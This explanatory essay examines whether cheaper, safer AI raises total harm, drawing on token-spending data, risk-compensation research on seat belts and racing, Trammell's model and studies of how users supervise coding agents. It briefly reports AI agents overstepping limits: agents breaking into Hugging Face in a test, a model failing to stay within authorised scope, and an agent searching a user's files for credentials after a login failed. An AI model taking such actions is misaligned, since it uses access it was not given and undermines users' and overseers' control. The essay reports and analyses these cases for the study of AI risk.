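The apparent elasticity could have fallen from 5.5 without buyers becoming less sensitive to price, because faster price cuts or slower general growth would also lower it. In the earlier example, the true elasticity was 1 and use grew by 60 per cent a quarter for reasons other than price, so a 20 per cent price cut produced an apparent elasticity of 3.1. If the price had halved instead, use would have risen 3.2-fold and the apparent elasticity would have been 1.7. OpenRouter's explanation for the drop is that demand remains strong but buyers have learned to use AI more efficiently.

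Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, found a similar slowdown. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), by lead economist Ara Kharazian, reports that the average price businesses paid fell by 41 per cent between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Volume was rising, but Kharazian thought it might not rise fast enough to make up for the lower price. Businesses told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for their staff.

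According to Ramp's later figures, reported in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), token spending jumped by 42 per cent in July, then grew by only 1.5 per cent over August and September together. In October it rose by 1.65 per cent while the average price fell by 21 per cent. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke" (Freedom Bunker, 2026). He suggested that models had become intelligent enough for much of the work businesses buy them for, so businesses had less reason to pay for better ones. But he said the change might not last.

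The pattern may already have ended. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12 per cent higher than a month earlier and volume 27 per cent higher. Attributing all the growth to price gives an elasticity of about 1.1 for October and 1.9 for the month to mid-November. Buyers' sensitivity to price can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so the monthly figures are too noisy to show whether the pattern has ended.

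Ramp also revises its figures as late transactions come in. It first put July spending by the top 1 per cent of firms at about $7,400 per employee, then raised this to about $8,000. By October its figure for July was $9,873, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). A recent month that looks flat may therefore show growth after revision.

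Both companies have a commercial interest here. OpenRouter charges customers 5.5 per cent when they buy credit, so it earns more when they spend more, and a report about a successful discount also promotes its marketplace. Ramp sells services that help companies manage their spending. It also buys tokens rather than selling them, as Glyman pointed out, so it benefits from lower prices, but many of its investors have also invested in Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues could collect token counts from OpenRouter's public pages, but outsiders have no similar way to check Ramp's card records.

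### Flat spending with rising volume

Investors care about total spending on AI because it pays for the data centres. Economists who study the Jevons paradox care about it as a measure of the resources that AI consumes. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, spending measures those resources because the price of a token equals the cost of producing it. A fall in price raises spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

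Harm depends on what AI systems do rather than on how much people spend on them. If the price halves and spending stays flat, volume doubles, and so does total harm unless each use becomes safer or has lower stakes. The table shows what happens after the price halves at three elasticities, with the stakes unchanged.

| Elasticity | Spending | Volume | Fall in failure rate needed to keep total harm constant |
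|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down 29% | Up 41% | 29% |
| 1.0 | No change | Up 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | Up 41% | Up 183% | 65% |

Spending falls in the first row, so an investor would say that the Jevons paradox had failed, but total harm would still rise if the failure rate fell by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5 and a failure rate that falls by three quarters, total harm drops by 29 per cent even though spending rises. As in the earlier derivation, an elasticity of 1 is the threshold for harm only if the price and the failure rate fall by the same proportion.

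Ramp's figures imply that businesses used 29 per cent more tokens in October than in September, although investors saw the figures as a sign of stagnation. If harm otherwise rises in step with tokens, harm per token would have had to fall by 22 per cent in one month to keep the total constant. For OpenRouter's 44-fold increase, it would have had to fall by 98 per cent in less than a year. The 7.6-fold rise in spending, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that a fall of 87 per cent was enough.

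### Tokens and actions

Those calculations treat tokens as actions, but one action may take a few hundred tokens or several million. The number depends heavily on whether an agent does the work, because at every step an agent typically sends the model its instructions and a record of everything it has done so far.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens to the record at each step. Because it resends the instructions and the whole record every time, it sends the model 145,000 tokens over ten steps and 5.95 million over 100. Ten times as many steps use 41 times as many tokens, and either run may produce a single code change.

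Most of the repeated text is *cached*, meaning the seller has stored the results of processing it and charges much less to reuse it. Freedom Bunker reports that cached prompts made up more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter. By August 2026, agents were using about five times as many tokens there as people were.

Caching can also make use look more responsive to price than it is. In the same example, suppose new tokens cost $1 per million and cached tokens cost $0.10. The average price is then $0.22 per million for the ten-step job and $0.12 for the 100-step job, because a larger share of the longer job's tokens are cached. An analyst who saw only the totals would see the average price nearly halve and use rise 41-fold, and would calculate an elasticity of about 5.9, even though no seller had cut a price. Agents were spreading quickly in 2026, so this could explain part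 of OpenRouter's high early figure if its average price includes cached tokens.

Models also produce *reasoning tokens*, the intermediate steps they write before giving an answer. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens on the same action and may be less likely to get it wrong, so token use can rise while harm falls. The number of actions can also double with no change in token use, if a new model needs half as many tokens for each action.

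Most AI actions could do little harm. Nearly half of the recent tokens that Demirer and colleagues classified were for programming, and about 15 per cent were for role-play, where mistakes are usually harmless. A programming mistake could injure someone if, for example, the program controls a pump. The price users pay doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. They paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher in search results, but only 16 cents for legal work.

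Token use is also concentrated in a small part of the economy. Ramp found that 1 per cent of companies account for about 80 per cent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the big spenders are venture-backed technology firms. The median company spends only $12 to $15 per employee per month, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Kharazian doubts that medical offices or car dealerships will ever need as much AI as the heaviest users. But if medical offices let AI choose drug doses, exposure could rise a lot with little change in total token use.

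To know whether exposure is growing, we would need to count actions by type and know the stakes of each type. For example, a bank could count the payments an agent makes and record their value, regardless of how many tokens the agent used to make each one.

Demand for AI could respond weakly to token prices and still respond strongly to reliability, because tokens may be only a small part of the full price of using AI. Suppose a firm pays $1 for the tokens behind a code change and $9 for an engineer to check it. Halving the token price lowers the full price by only 5 per cent. If the firm then orders 10 per cent more changes, the elasticity is 0.14 with respect to the token price but about 1.9 with respect to the full price. A model so reliable that the firm could skip the check would lower the full price far more than any cut in token prices could.

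## Risk compensation: taking more risk because a system is safer

A driver whose car gets better brakes can respond by driving more miles or by following the car in front more closely. Driving more miles raises volume. Following more closely is *risk compensation*, and it makes each mile riskier than it would be if the driver had the new brakes but kept the old following distance. Suppose the brakes alone would cut accidents per mile by 10 per cent, but drivers follow so much more closely that accidents per mile fall by only 6 per cent. Compensation has offset 40 per cent of the gain. Drivers can also compensate by going faster, which raises the stakes because a faster crash does more damage.

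In the demand models above, only the engineers who build a system determine its failure rate, but with risk compensation, users also affect it. A programmer who stops reading an AI agent's code because it is nearly always right will miss some mistakes she used to catch, so harmful mistakes fall by less than the agent's own mistakes do.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called *risk homeostasis*. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, summarise it as the idea that people have a fixed target for their risk of dying and adjust their driving to meet it. If Wilde was right, a safety device can't make drivers safer for long unless it also changes their target. Risk compensation is the weaker claim that people offset some of the gain. Hardly anyone doubts that they sometimes do, since people would surely drive more gently if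 a steel spike stuck out of the steering wheel.

### Seat belts

Peltzman's 1975 finding that the American safety rules had not reduced road deaths implied an offset of about 100 per cent. It was the result he put forward "most confidently", in a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes. He and a research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with actual deaths. The result depends heavily on the estimate. If 50,000 people died in a year, for example, an estimate of 50,000 deaths without the rules would mean that the rules saved nobody, while an estimate of 55,000 would mean that they saved 5,000.

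Critics disputed Peltzman's estimate. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains Joksch's critique and Peltzman's reply. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. He reconstructed the equations Peltzman had fitted to past trends and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his results from trends over time on important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected Peltzman's theory that better-protected drivers take more risks to save time that they can spend earning money. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or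 no offset.

Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to do it again. He still defended the theory, and said the remaining debate was about how large the response is in particular cases.

Cohen and Einav could better estimate what would have happened without seat belt laws because states adopted them at different times. New York began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. Cohen and Einav used data from 1983 to 1997 to compare states that had just adopted a law with states that hadn't. They also counted deaths among car occupants separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside cars, so a seat belt law can affect them only by changing how people drive.

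Cohen and Einav found that a 10 per cent increase in seat belt use, for example from 50 to 55 per cent of people, reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3 per cent and had no clear effect on deaths outside cars. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so they isolated the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. The raw data had seemed to support Peltzman, because states where more people wore seat belts had more deaths both inside and outside cars.

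The second result, for deaths outside cars, has a wide margin of error, from a fall of 2.8 per cent to a rise of 2.0 per cent. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people were dying each year, so a 2.0 per cent rise would mean about 100 more deaths outside cars, against about 450 fewer inside them. The study is therefore consistent with some risk compensation, but hard to reconcile with enough to cancel the whole benefit.

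Seat belts saved fewer people than the government expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Compensation could explain part of the gap if belted drivers took risks that mainly endangered themselves. The gap may also exist because the last people to start wearing seat belts differ from the first. Cohen and Einav found no clear effect on the number of accidents, which should rise if people drive less carefully. But they had those figures for only 17 states over six years, and the police never hear about many minor accidents.

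Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. The main estimates showed no clear effect on deaths among people outside cars, but a few alternative estimates suggested compensation. With more weight given to populous states, for instance, non-occupant deaths rose in most versions of the analysis after a state strengthened an existing law.

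The evidence on seat belt laws fits risk homeostasis less well than risk compensation. If drivers had a fixed target for risk, the benefit of a law should fade as they adjusted. Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit grew, from a 5 per cent fall in occupant deaths in the year a law took effect to nearly 9 per cent after four or more years. Wilde could reply that the laws had lowered drivers' target, but if the target can change to fit any result, the theory predicts very little.

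### Racing drivers

Researchers have found clearer evidence of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Ordinary accident statistics mix different drivers, roads, cars and weather, whereas in NASCAR the same drivers race similar cars on the same tracks, and everyone has to use the safety equipment. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports that the economist Russell Sobel chose the sport for this reason.

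Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the study used data from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 per cent improvement in safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. The study also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, who had more accidents as cars improved.

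That is strong evidence of a fairly small effect. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, a car that is 10 per cent safer leads to about 8 per cent fewer injuries (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918), so drivers offset about a fifth of the gain. The drivers had more accidents but fewer injuries, so safety didn't backfire for them, despite the headline in Insurance Journal.

Other racing studies point to larger effects. *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, by Pope and Tollison (2010), found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, they faced the extra accidents without the extra protection. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a complete offset in Formula One from 1963 to 1973, where safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged.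 Drivers responded more to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them.

Racing drivers probably compensate more than commuters because they have more to gain. A racing driver may win by braking a little later, while a commuter may only reach the next red light sooner. Racing drivers also know what protects them, whereas most commuters crash so rarely that they may never notice that their cars have become safer. And traffic and speed limits already hold commuters back, so reducing their fear of an accident makes little difference to their speed.

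AI users and developers are likely to vary in the same way. A trading firm or AI developer with close rivals can gain a lot by taking more risk with a safer system, and it employs people who can measure how much safer the system is. Someone who uses a chatbot to reword letters has little to gain from taking more risk.

### A model in which safety work backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model in which compensation can exceed 100 per cent even though the developer understands the risks perfectly. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable an AI system is or how widely to deploy it. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The system may cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the probability that everyone survives is

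e^(−C/S)

More capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely. If everyone survives, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without the system. The payoff in a catastrophe is zero. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops when these are equal, at

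C = S − k

If S is below k, the developer sets C to zero, because even a little capability isn't worth the danger. Otherwise the probability of survival is

e^(−(1 − k/S))

This falls as S rises if k is positive. The table uses k = 1 and also shows the case where the developer has no use for C above 4.

| Safety work, S | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C with a limit of 4 | Survival with a limit of 4 |
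|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.82 |

When S doubles, the developer could double C and leave everyone as safe as before. With k = 1, however, the developer more than doubles C, raising it from 4 to 9 when S goes from 5 to 10, for example. When S is low, the developer has a good reason to be cautious, because life without the system is worth something. As C grows, that fixed value matters less compared with what the system can provide.

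The developer's choice is rational, because without a limit its expected payoff rises from 1.0 at S = 1 to 1.2 at S = 2 and 4.1 at S = 10. But for a person who gets none of the benefits, the only change is that the chance of survival falls from 100 per cent to 41 per cent.

The chance of survival falls this way only because k is positive. If k is zero, the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work people do. If k is negative, safety work makes survival more likely. With k = −1, the chance rises from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.33 at S = 10.

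The limit on C changes the result more. Once the developer reaches C = 4, it can't respond to further safety work by raising C, so that work only makes people safer. In the stakes model, harm likewise rose until users ran out of tasks to automate, then fell. Trammell considers a limit realistic and expects compensation to be only partial in most cases.

Survival also depends on when the developer responds to a change in S and what it believes S to be. Suppose S rises from 2 to 4 while the developer keeps C at 1, either because it needs time to build something more capable or because it hasn't noticed the improvement. Survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78, then drops to 0.47 once the developer responds by raising C to 3. If S is really 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it still chooses C = 3, and survival is only 0.22.

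The developer's choice also depends on the kind of safety work. The formula assumes that safety work reduces risk by a larger proportion when capability is high, so adding capability increases risk by less than it otherwise would. A method that made a moderately capable system safer but did nothing for a more capable one would instead give the developer a reason to stay with the moderate system.

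### Whether developers are holding back

A reader of Trammell's model objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". If a developer is already going as fast as it can, making its systems safer can't speed it up. The reader didn't think developers were holding back much in 2024. On that view, they would already have been at the table's limit of C = 4, where more safety work simply helps. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but expected restraint to increase as systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

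By 2026 some developers were visibly holding back. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI took a two-week pause in the summer from the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. This followed a July test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

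The pauses are fairly weak evidence of the restraint the model requires. They lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only days after restarting the large training run. A developer that stops for two weeks and then resumes is still working at close to its maximum speed.

The shelved model is better evidence, because OpenAI wanted to sell it but held it back over safety. A method that kept the model within its scope would presumably lead to its release. That would be the kind of response to safety work that Trammell describes, but it wouldn't necessarily increase total harm. Harm could fall if customers switched to GPT-6.1 Astra from a less reliable model. It would be more likely to rise if customers gave the new model work that nobody had trusted the old one to do.

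### The climber and the chalk

*AI Safety* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes a more radical argument, which doesn't depend on anyone becoming less careful. They think safety measures for AI may work like chalk given to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she gets the chalk when she is four feet up, it will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument has four premises.

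1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and they don't extend it to all safety measures: sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time. They also allow for uncertainty about how bad a fall from a given height would be, but under the first premise, the fall itself is still certain.

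A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that. An AI project runs for up to ten years and stops after its first failure. A failure in the first year would cost $1 billion, and the cost doubles every year, reaching $512 billion in the tenth. In the middle columns of the table, the project can get through all ten years without failing, but in the last column it is certain to fail in the tenth year if it hasn't failed earlier.

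| Chance of failure each year | Chance of failing within ten years | Expected loss | Expected loss if failure is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 10% | 65% | $45 billion | $223 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $9 billion | $472 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | $1 billion | $508 billion |

If failure is certain, every improvement in safety increases the expected loss, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. If failure isn't certain, the first improvement still increases the expected loss by a lot, because it mostly postpones failure. Later improvements mostly prevent failure, and the expected loss falls below its starting level. So the argument can hold even when failure is only fairly likely, but it gives no reason to oppose safety measures good enough to prevent most failures altogether.

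The first of three replies that Cappelen and colleagues consider is *optimism*, the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction doesn't. They also argue that if safety and danger grow together, danger will eventually grow faster for a while, and a late lapse will be worse than an early one. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make failure impossible forever, but they are weaker for a limited period. Over the ten years in the example, an annual failure chance of 0.1 per cent is far from perfect but still cuts the expected loss by about 80 per cent.

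The second reply is *mitigation*, or limiting the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system might release. But they think it faces the same obstacles as prevention, and some losses, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that handles fixed to the rock face might be worth having even if they help the climber go higher, since she could grab them as she fell. An AI developer's equivalent might be a strict spending limit that stays in place as the system improves.

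The third reply, *holism*, is that we should look at everything that happens, not just the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. The first attack is then far deadlier, because it hits the town, but you have still saved 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept that saving the village is right if the other attacks will happen regardless, but they doubt that this is true of AI disasters. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, just as the town might improve its defences after the village is destroyed.

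The argument therefore holds only if early failures do some good, by stopping development or making people more careful. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a failure can do this without killing anyone. Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it kills at least 10,000 people. If developers learn from much smaller incidents, they can guard against the large ones without losing the warnings.

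Even without a disaster, people may become more cautious as the stakes rise, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out. A firm that lets an AI agent answer routine emails unsupervised might insist on approving every large payment. This would weaken the second premise of the climber argument, because a more powerful system would also have more careful users. But caution doesn't always last. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40 per cent, according to Building Speed. Claims returned to normal after six weeks, and deaths returned to normal within two years.

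## How agents are given more permission and higher stakes

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Its user decides how freely it may use these tools. Premise 2 is that people give agents more freedom and more serious work as the agents improve. Software companies log much of what their users allow, so at least part of this premise can be checked.

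Suppose the owner of a small firm uses an agent to pay invoices. At first it drafts each payment and she approves it. Later she might let payments under $500 go through without her approval, connect the agent to the payroll system, or let it work all night instead of ten minutes at a time. She might also let it send money immediately instead of putting payments in a queue that she can cancel until the evening. All of these changes add to expected harm. Without approval, more of the agent's mistakes turn into losses, which raises the failure rate. Wider access and irreversible actions raise the loss from each mistake. A longer run gives the agent time to repeat a mistake, or build on it, before anyone looks.

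An owner can loosen one control on an agent while tightening another. If she stops approving its payments but caps the account at $1,000, she supervises less but may also have less to lose. Figures on approval are the easiest to find, but they aren't enough to show that agents are given both more permission and higher stakes.

### What users of a coding agent allow

Claude Code, a programming agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times switched them off in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

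Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That may be right, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file. Users also interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent of interruptions) or the user already having enough help (7 per cent).

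This comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't directly test what happens when an agent becomes more reliable. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Everyone also begins on the strictest setting, so they can only switch to a setting that requires less approval.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have been gaining trust and attempting bigger projects. This length then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

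Data on Anthropic's own staff come closest to testing the premise. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, so interventions would have fallen even if staff had watched as closely as before.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is probably too high.

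If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 200 actions on a job will take one or two, on average, that nobody can undo. Most of those may be trivial, and a single snapshot can't show whether the share is growing. People also seem to supervise simple work more than complex work. In the same sample, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. But more complex tasks don't necessarily have higher stakes. A one-line change to a hospital's software could hurt many more people than a bug in a hobbyist's compiler.

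A later edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, with data from spring 2026, compares Claude Code with the company's chat products. Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. There was still a gap when both products used the same model. So a company can lead people to supervise less just by changing the product, without any gain in reliability to offset the added risk.

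Users don't always adopt more powerful agents. OpenAI began letting people buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but scaled the feature back in March 2026 and moved purchases to retailers' own apps and websites. People involved said the feature hadn't led to many sales, according to Freedom Bunker. SpaceX had more success with Grok Bot, which gives each agent a permanent computer in the cloud. By an outside estimate, its daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September 2026 to more than 600,000 by late October, but this doesn't show what they let the agents do.

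### Ramp's weekend test

In November 2026, Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens of Ramp Economics Lab looked for autonomous agents in business spending by examining how much AI use falls on Sundays. Agents that worked without people would not need to do less work on Sundays, and an agent that worked equally every day would do 14.3 per cent of its work then. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6.5 per cent for ordinary card transactions. Ramp concluded that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that businesses pay for.

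This is good evidence that few businesses run agents around the clock. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because it shows when people use agents but not how closely they watch them. If a programmer starts an agent on a Tuesday morning, turns off its approval requests and returns after lunch, the tokens it uses count as weekday use, just as they would if the programmer had read every line. Even the 45-minute turns in Anthropic's data fit within a working day.

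For the same reason, Ramp's figures are consistent with those from OpenRouter, where agents use far more tokens than people do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* explains that OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as human, agentic or mixed, using seven signals such as how often the model uses tools and the time between requests. These signals don't show whether someone is watching. Agents could do most of the work on OpenRouter and still do it mainly in office hours.

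An amount can also grow while its share of the total falls. If a firm's total token use grew tenfold over the year and its Sunday share fell as Ramp describes, its Sunday use would still have grown 6.4-fold.

It is also unclear why Sunday's share was so high at first. If part of AI use ran evenly through the week and the rest followed card spending, the even part would have been 42 per cent in late 2025 and zero a year later. It is hard to believe that so many businesses had autonomous agents and then switched them all off. More likely, many early users were enthusiasts at young technology firms who worked at weekends, and people with ordinary office hours joined later. If so, Sunday's share fell because the mix of users changed, and the fall is little evidence about their agents.

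### Why people check less

Suppose checking an agent's action costs $2 of an employee's time, catches 90 per cent of mistakes and prevents a $500 loss whenever it catches one. If the agent gets 1 per cent of actions wrong, a check prevents $4.50 of losses on average and is worth doing. If the agent gets 0.2 per cent wrong, a check prevents only 90 cents of losses, so an employer who bears the whole loss should stop checking. The combined cost of errors and checks then falls from $2.50 to $1.00 per action, but expected harm doubles from 50 cents to $1.00.

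People can also become worse at checking without deciding to, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed far fewer of its misses than the others did. When monitoring was their only job, people did well with either system.

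That result concerns constant reliability, which could be constantly poor, so it doesn't show that people check a better system less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites more direct evidence from an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, also found that complacency occurs when other work competes for attention. A person supervising a coding agent usually has other work, or at least other distractions. One regular user told researchers about scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

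That interview comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. Another interviewee said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed. Skilled programmers caught more, but experience with agents made no clear difference.

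Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11. Perhaps a single success made them relax, but this is only 11 cases from six people. Across the whole experiment, participants were no better at catching hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

Weaker checking can cancel a gain in reliability. In the table, the agent at first gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, and a person catches 90 per cent of those mistakes. The failure rate p counts only the uncaught mistakes, since the others do no harm.

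| Actions the agent gets wrong | Mistakes a person catches | Uncaught mistakes per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 140 |
| 0.2% | None | 200 |
| 0.05% | None | 50 |

If the agent becomes five times more reliable but the share of mistakes that people catch drops to 30 per cent, uncaught mistakes rise from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent of actions. People would have to catch at least half of the mistakes to prevent a rise.

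Checking can't fall below zero, however, so once the agent gets fewer than 0.1 per cent of actions wrong, uncaught mistakes fall below their starting level even if everyone has stopped looking. The effect also depends on the original checks having been good. If people had caught only half of the mistakes at first, 500 per 100,000 actions would have got through, and a fivefold improvement would have reduced that number even if all checking had stopped. So this kind of backfire is most likely where careful people supervise a mediocre agent that then becomes fairly good.

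People may also see a problem clearly and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets didn't allow for damage to their rubber seals, but hot gas damaged the seals on several early flights. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed after a very cold night, and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan called the process the *normalisation of deviance*. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before, so the process didn't require anyone to break a rule or stop paying attention.

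Something similar can happen with AI agents. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching its user's files for other credentials. If a search like that succeeds and the agent finishes the job, the user may be pleased and less inclined to object next time. After a few months, people may see these searches as a normal part of how the agent works.

### What a clean record proves

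Users often justify wider permissions by pointing to an agent's record. After n actions without a failure, a user can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that rate, n independent actions would all succeed about 5 per cent of the time. For 1,000 clean trials, the rule gives the earlier limit of three in a thousand.

After 10,000 actions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If a failure loses $10, the expected loss is at most 0.3 cents per action, which hardly anyone would worry about. If the user then lets the agent take actions that lose $1 million when they fail, the expected loss could be as high as $300 per action. This assumes that the agent is as reliable on the new task as on the old one, but 10,000 correct restaurant bookings are very little evidence that it can handle bank transfers.

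Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. The software would surely change many times before then, and each change would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted.

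Weak checking makes a record even less informative. If people catch only 30 per cent of failures and never learn about the rest, the limit becomes 3/(0.3n). Then 10,000 actions with no known failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000. Users who check less therefore tend to see fewer failures and have less reason to trust the record.

A user can get better evidence by testing the agent on high-stakes work before its actions have real consequences. For example, a bank could have an agent reprocess last year's large transfers without moving any money. These trials would resemble the real task, but the bank would still need many of them. In the stakes model above, a user who believes the failure rate has halved may accept twice the stakes, so a mistaken belief could lead to large losses.

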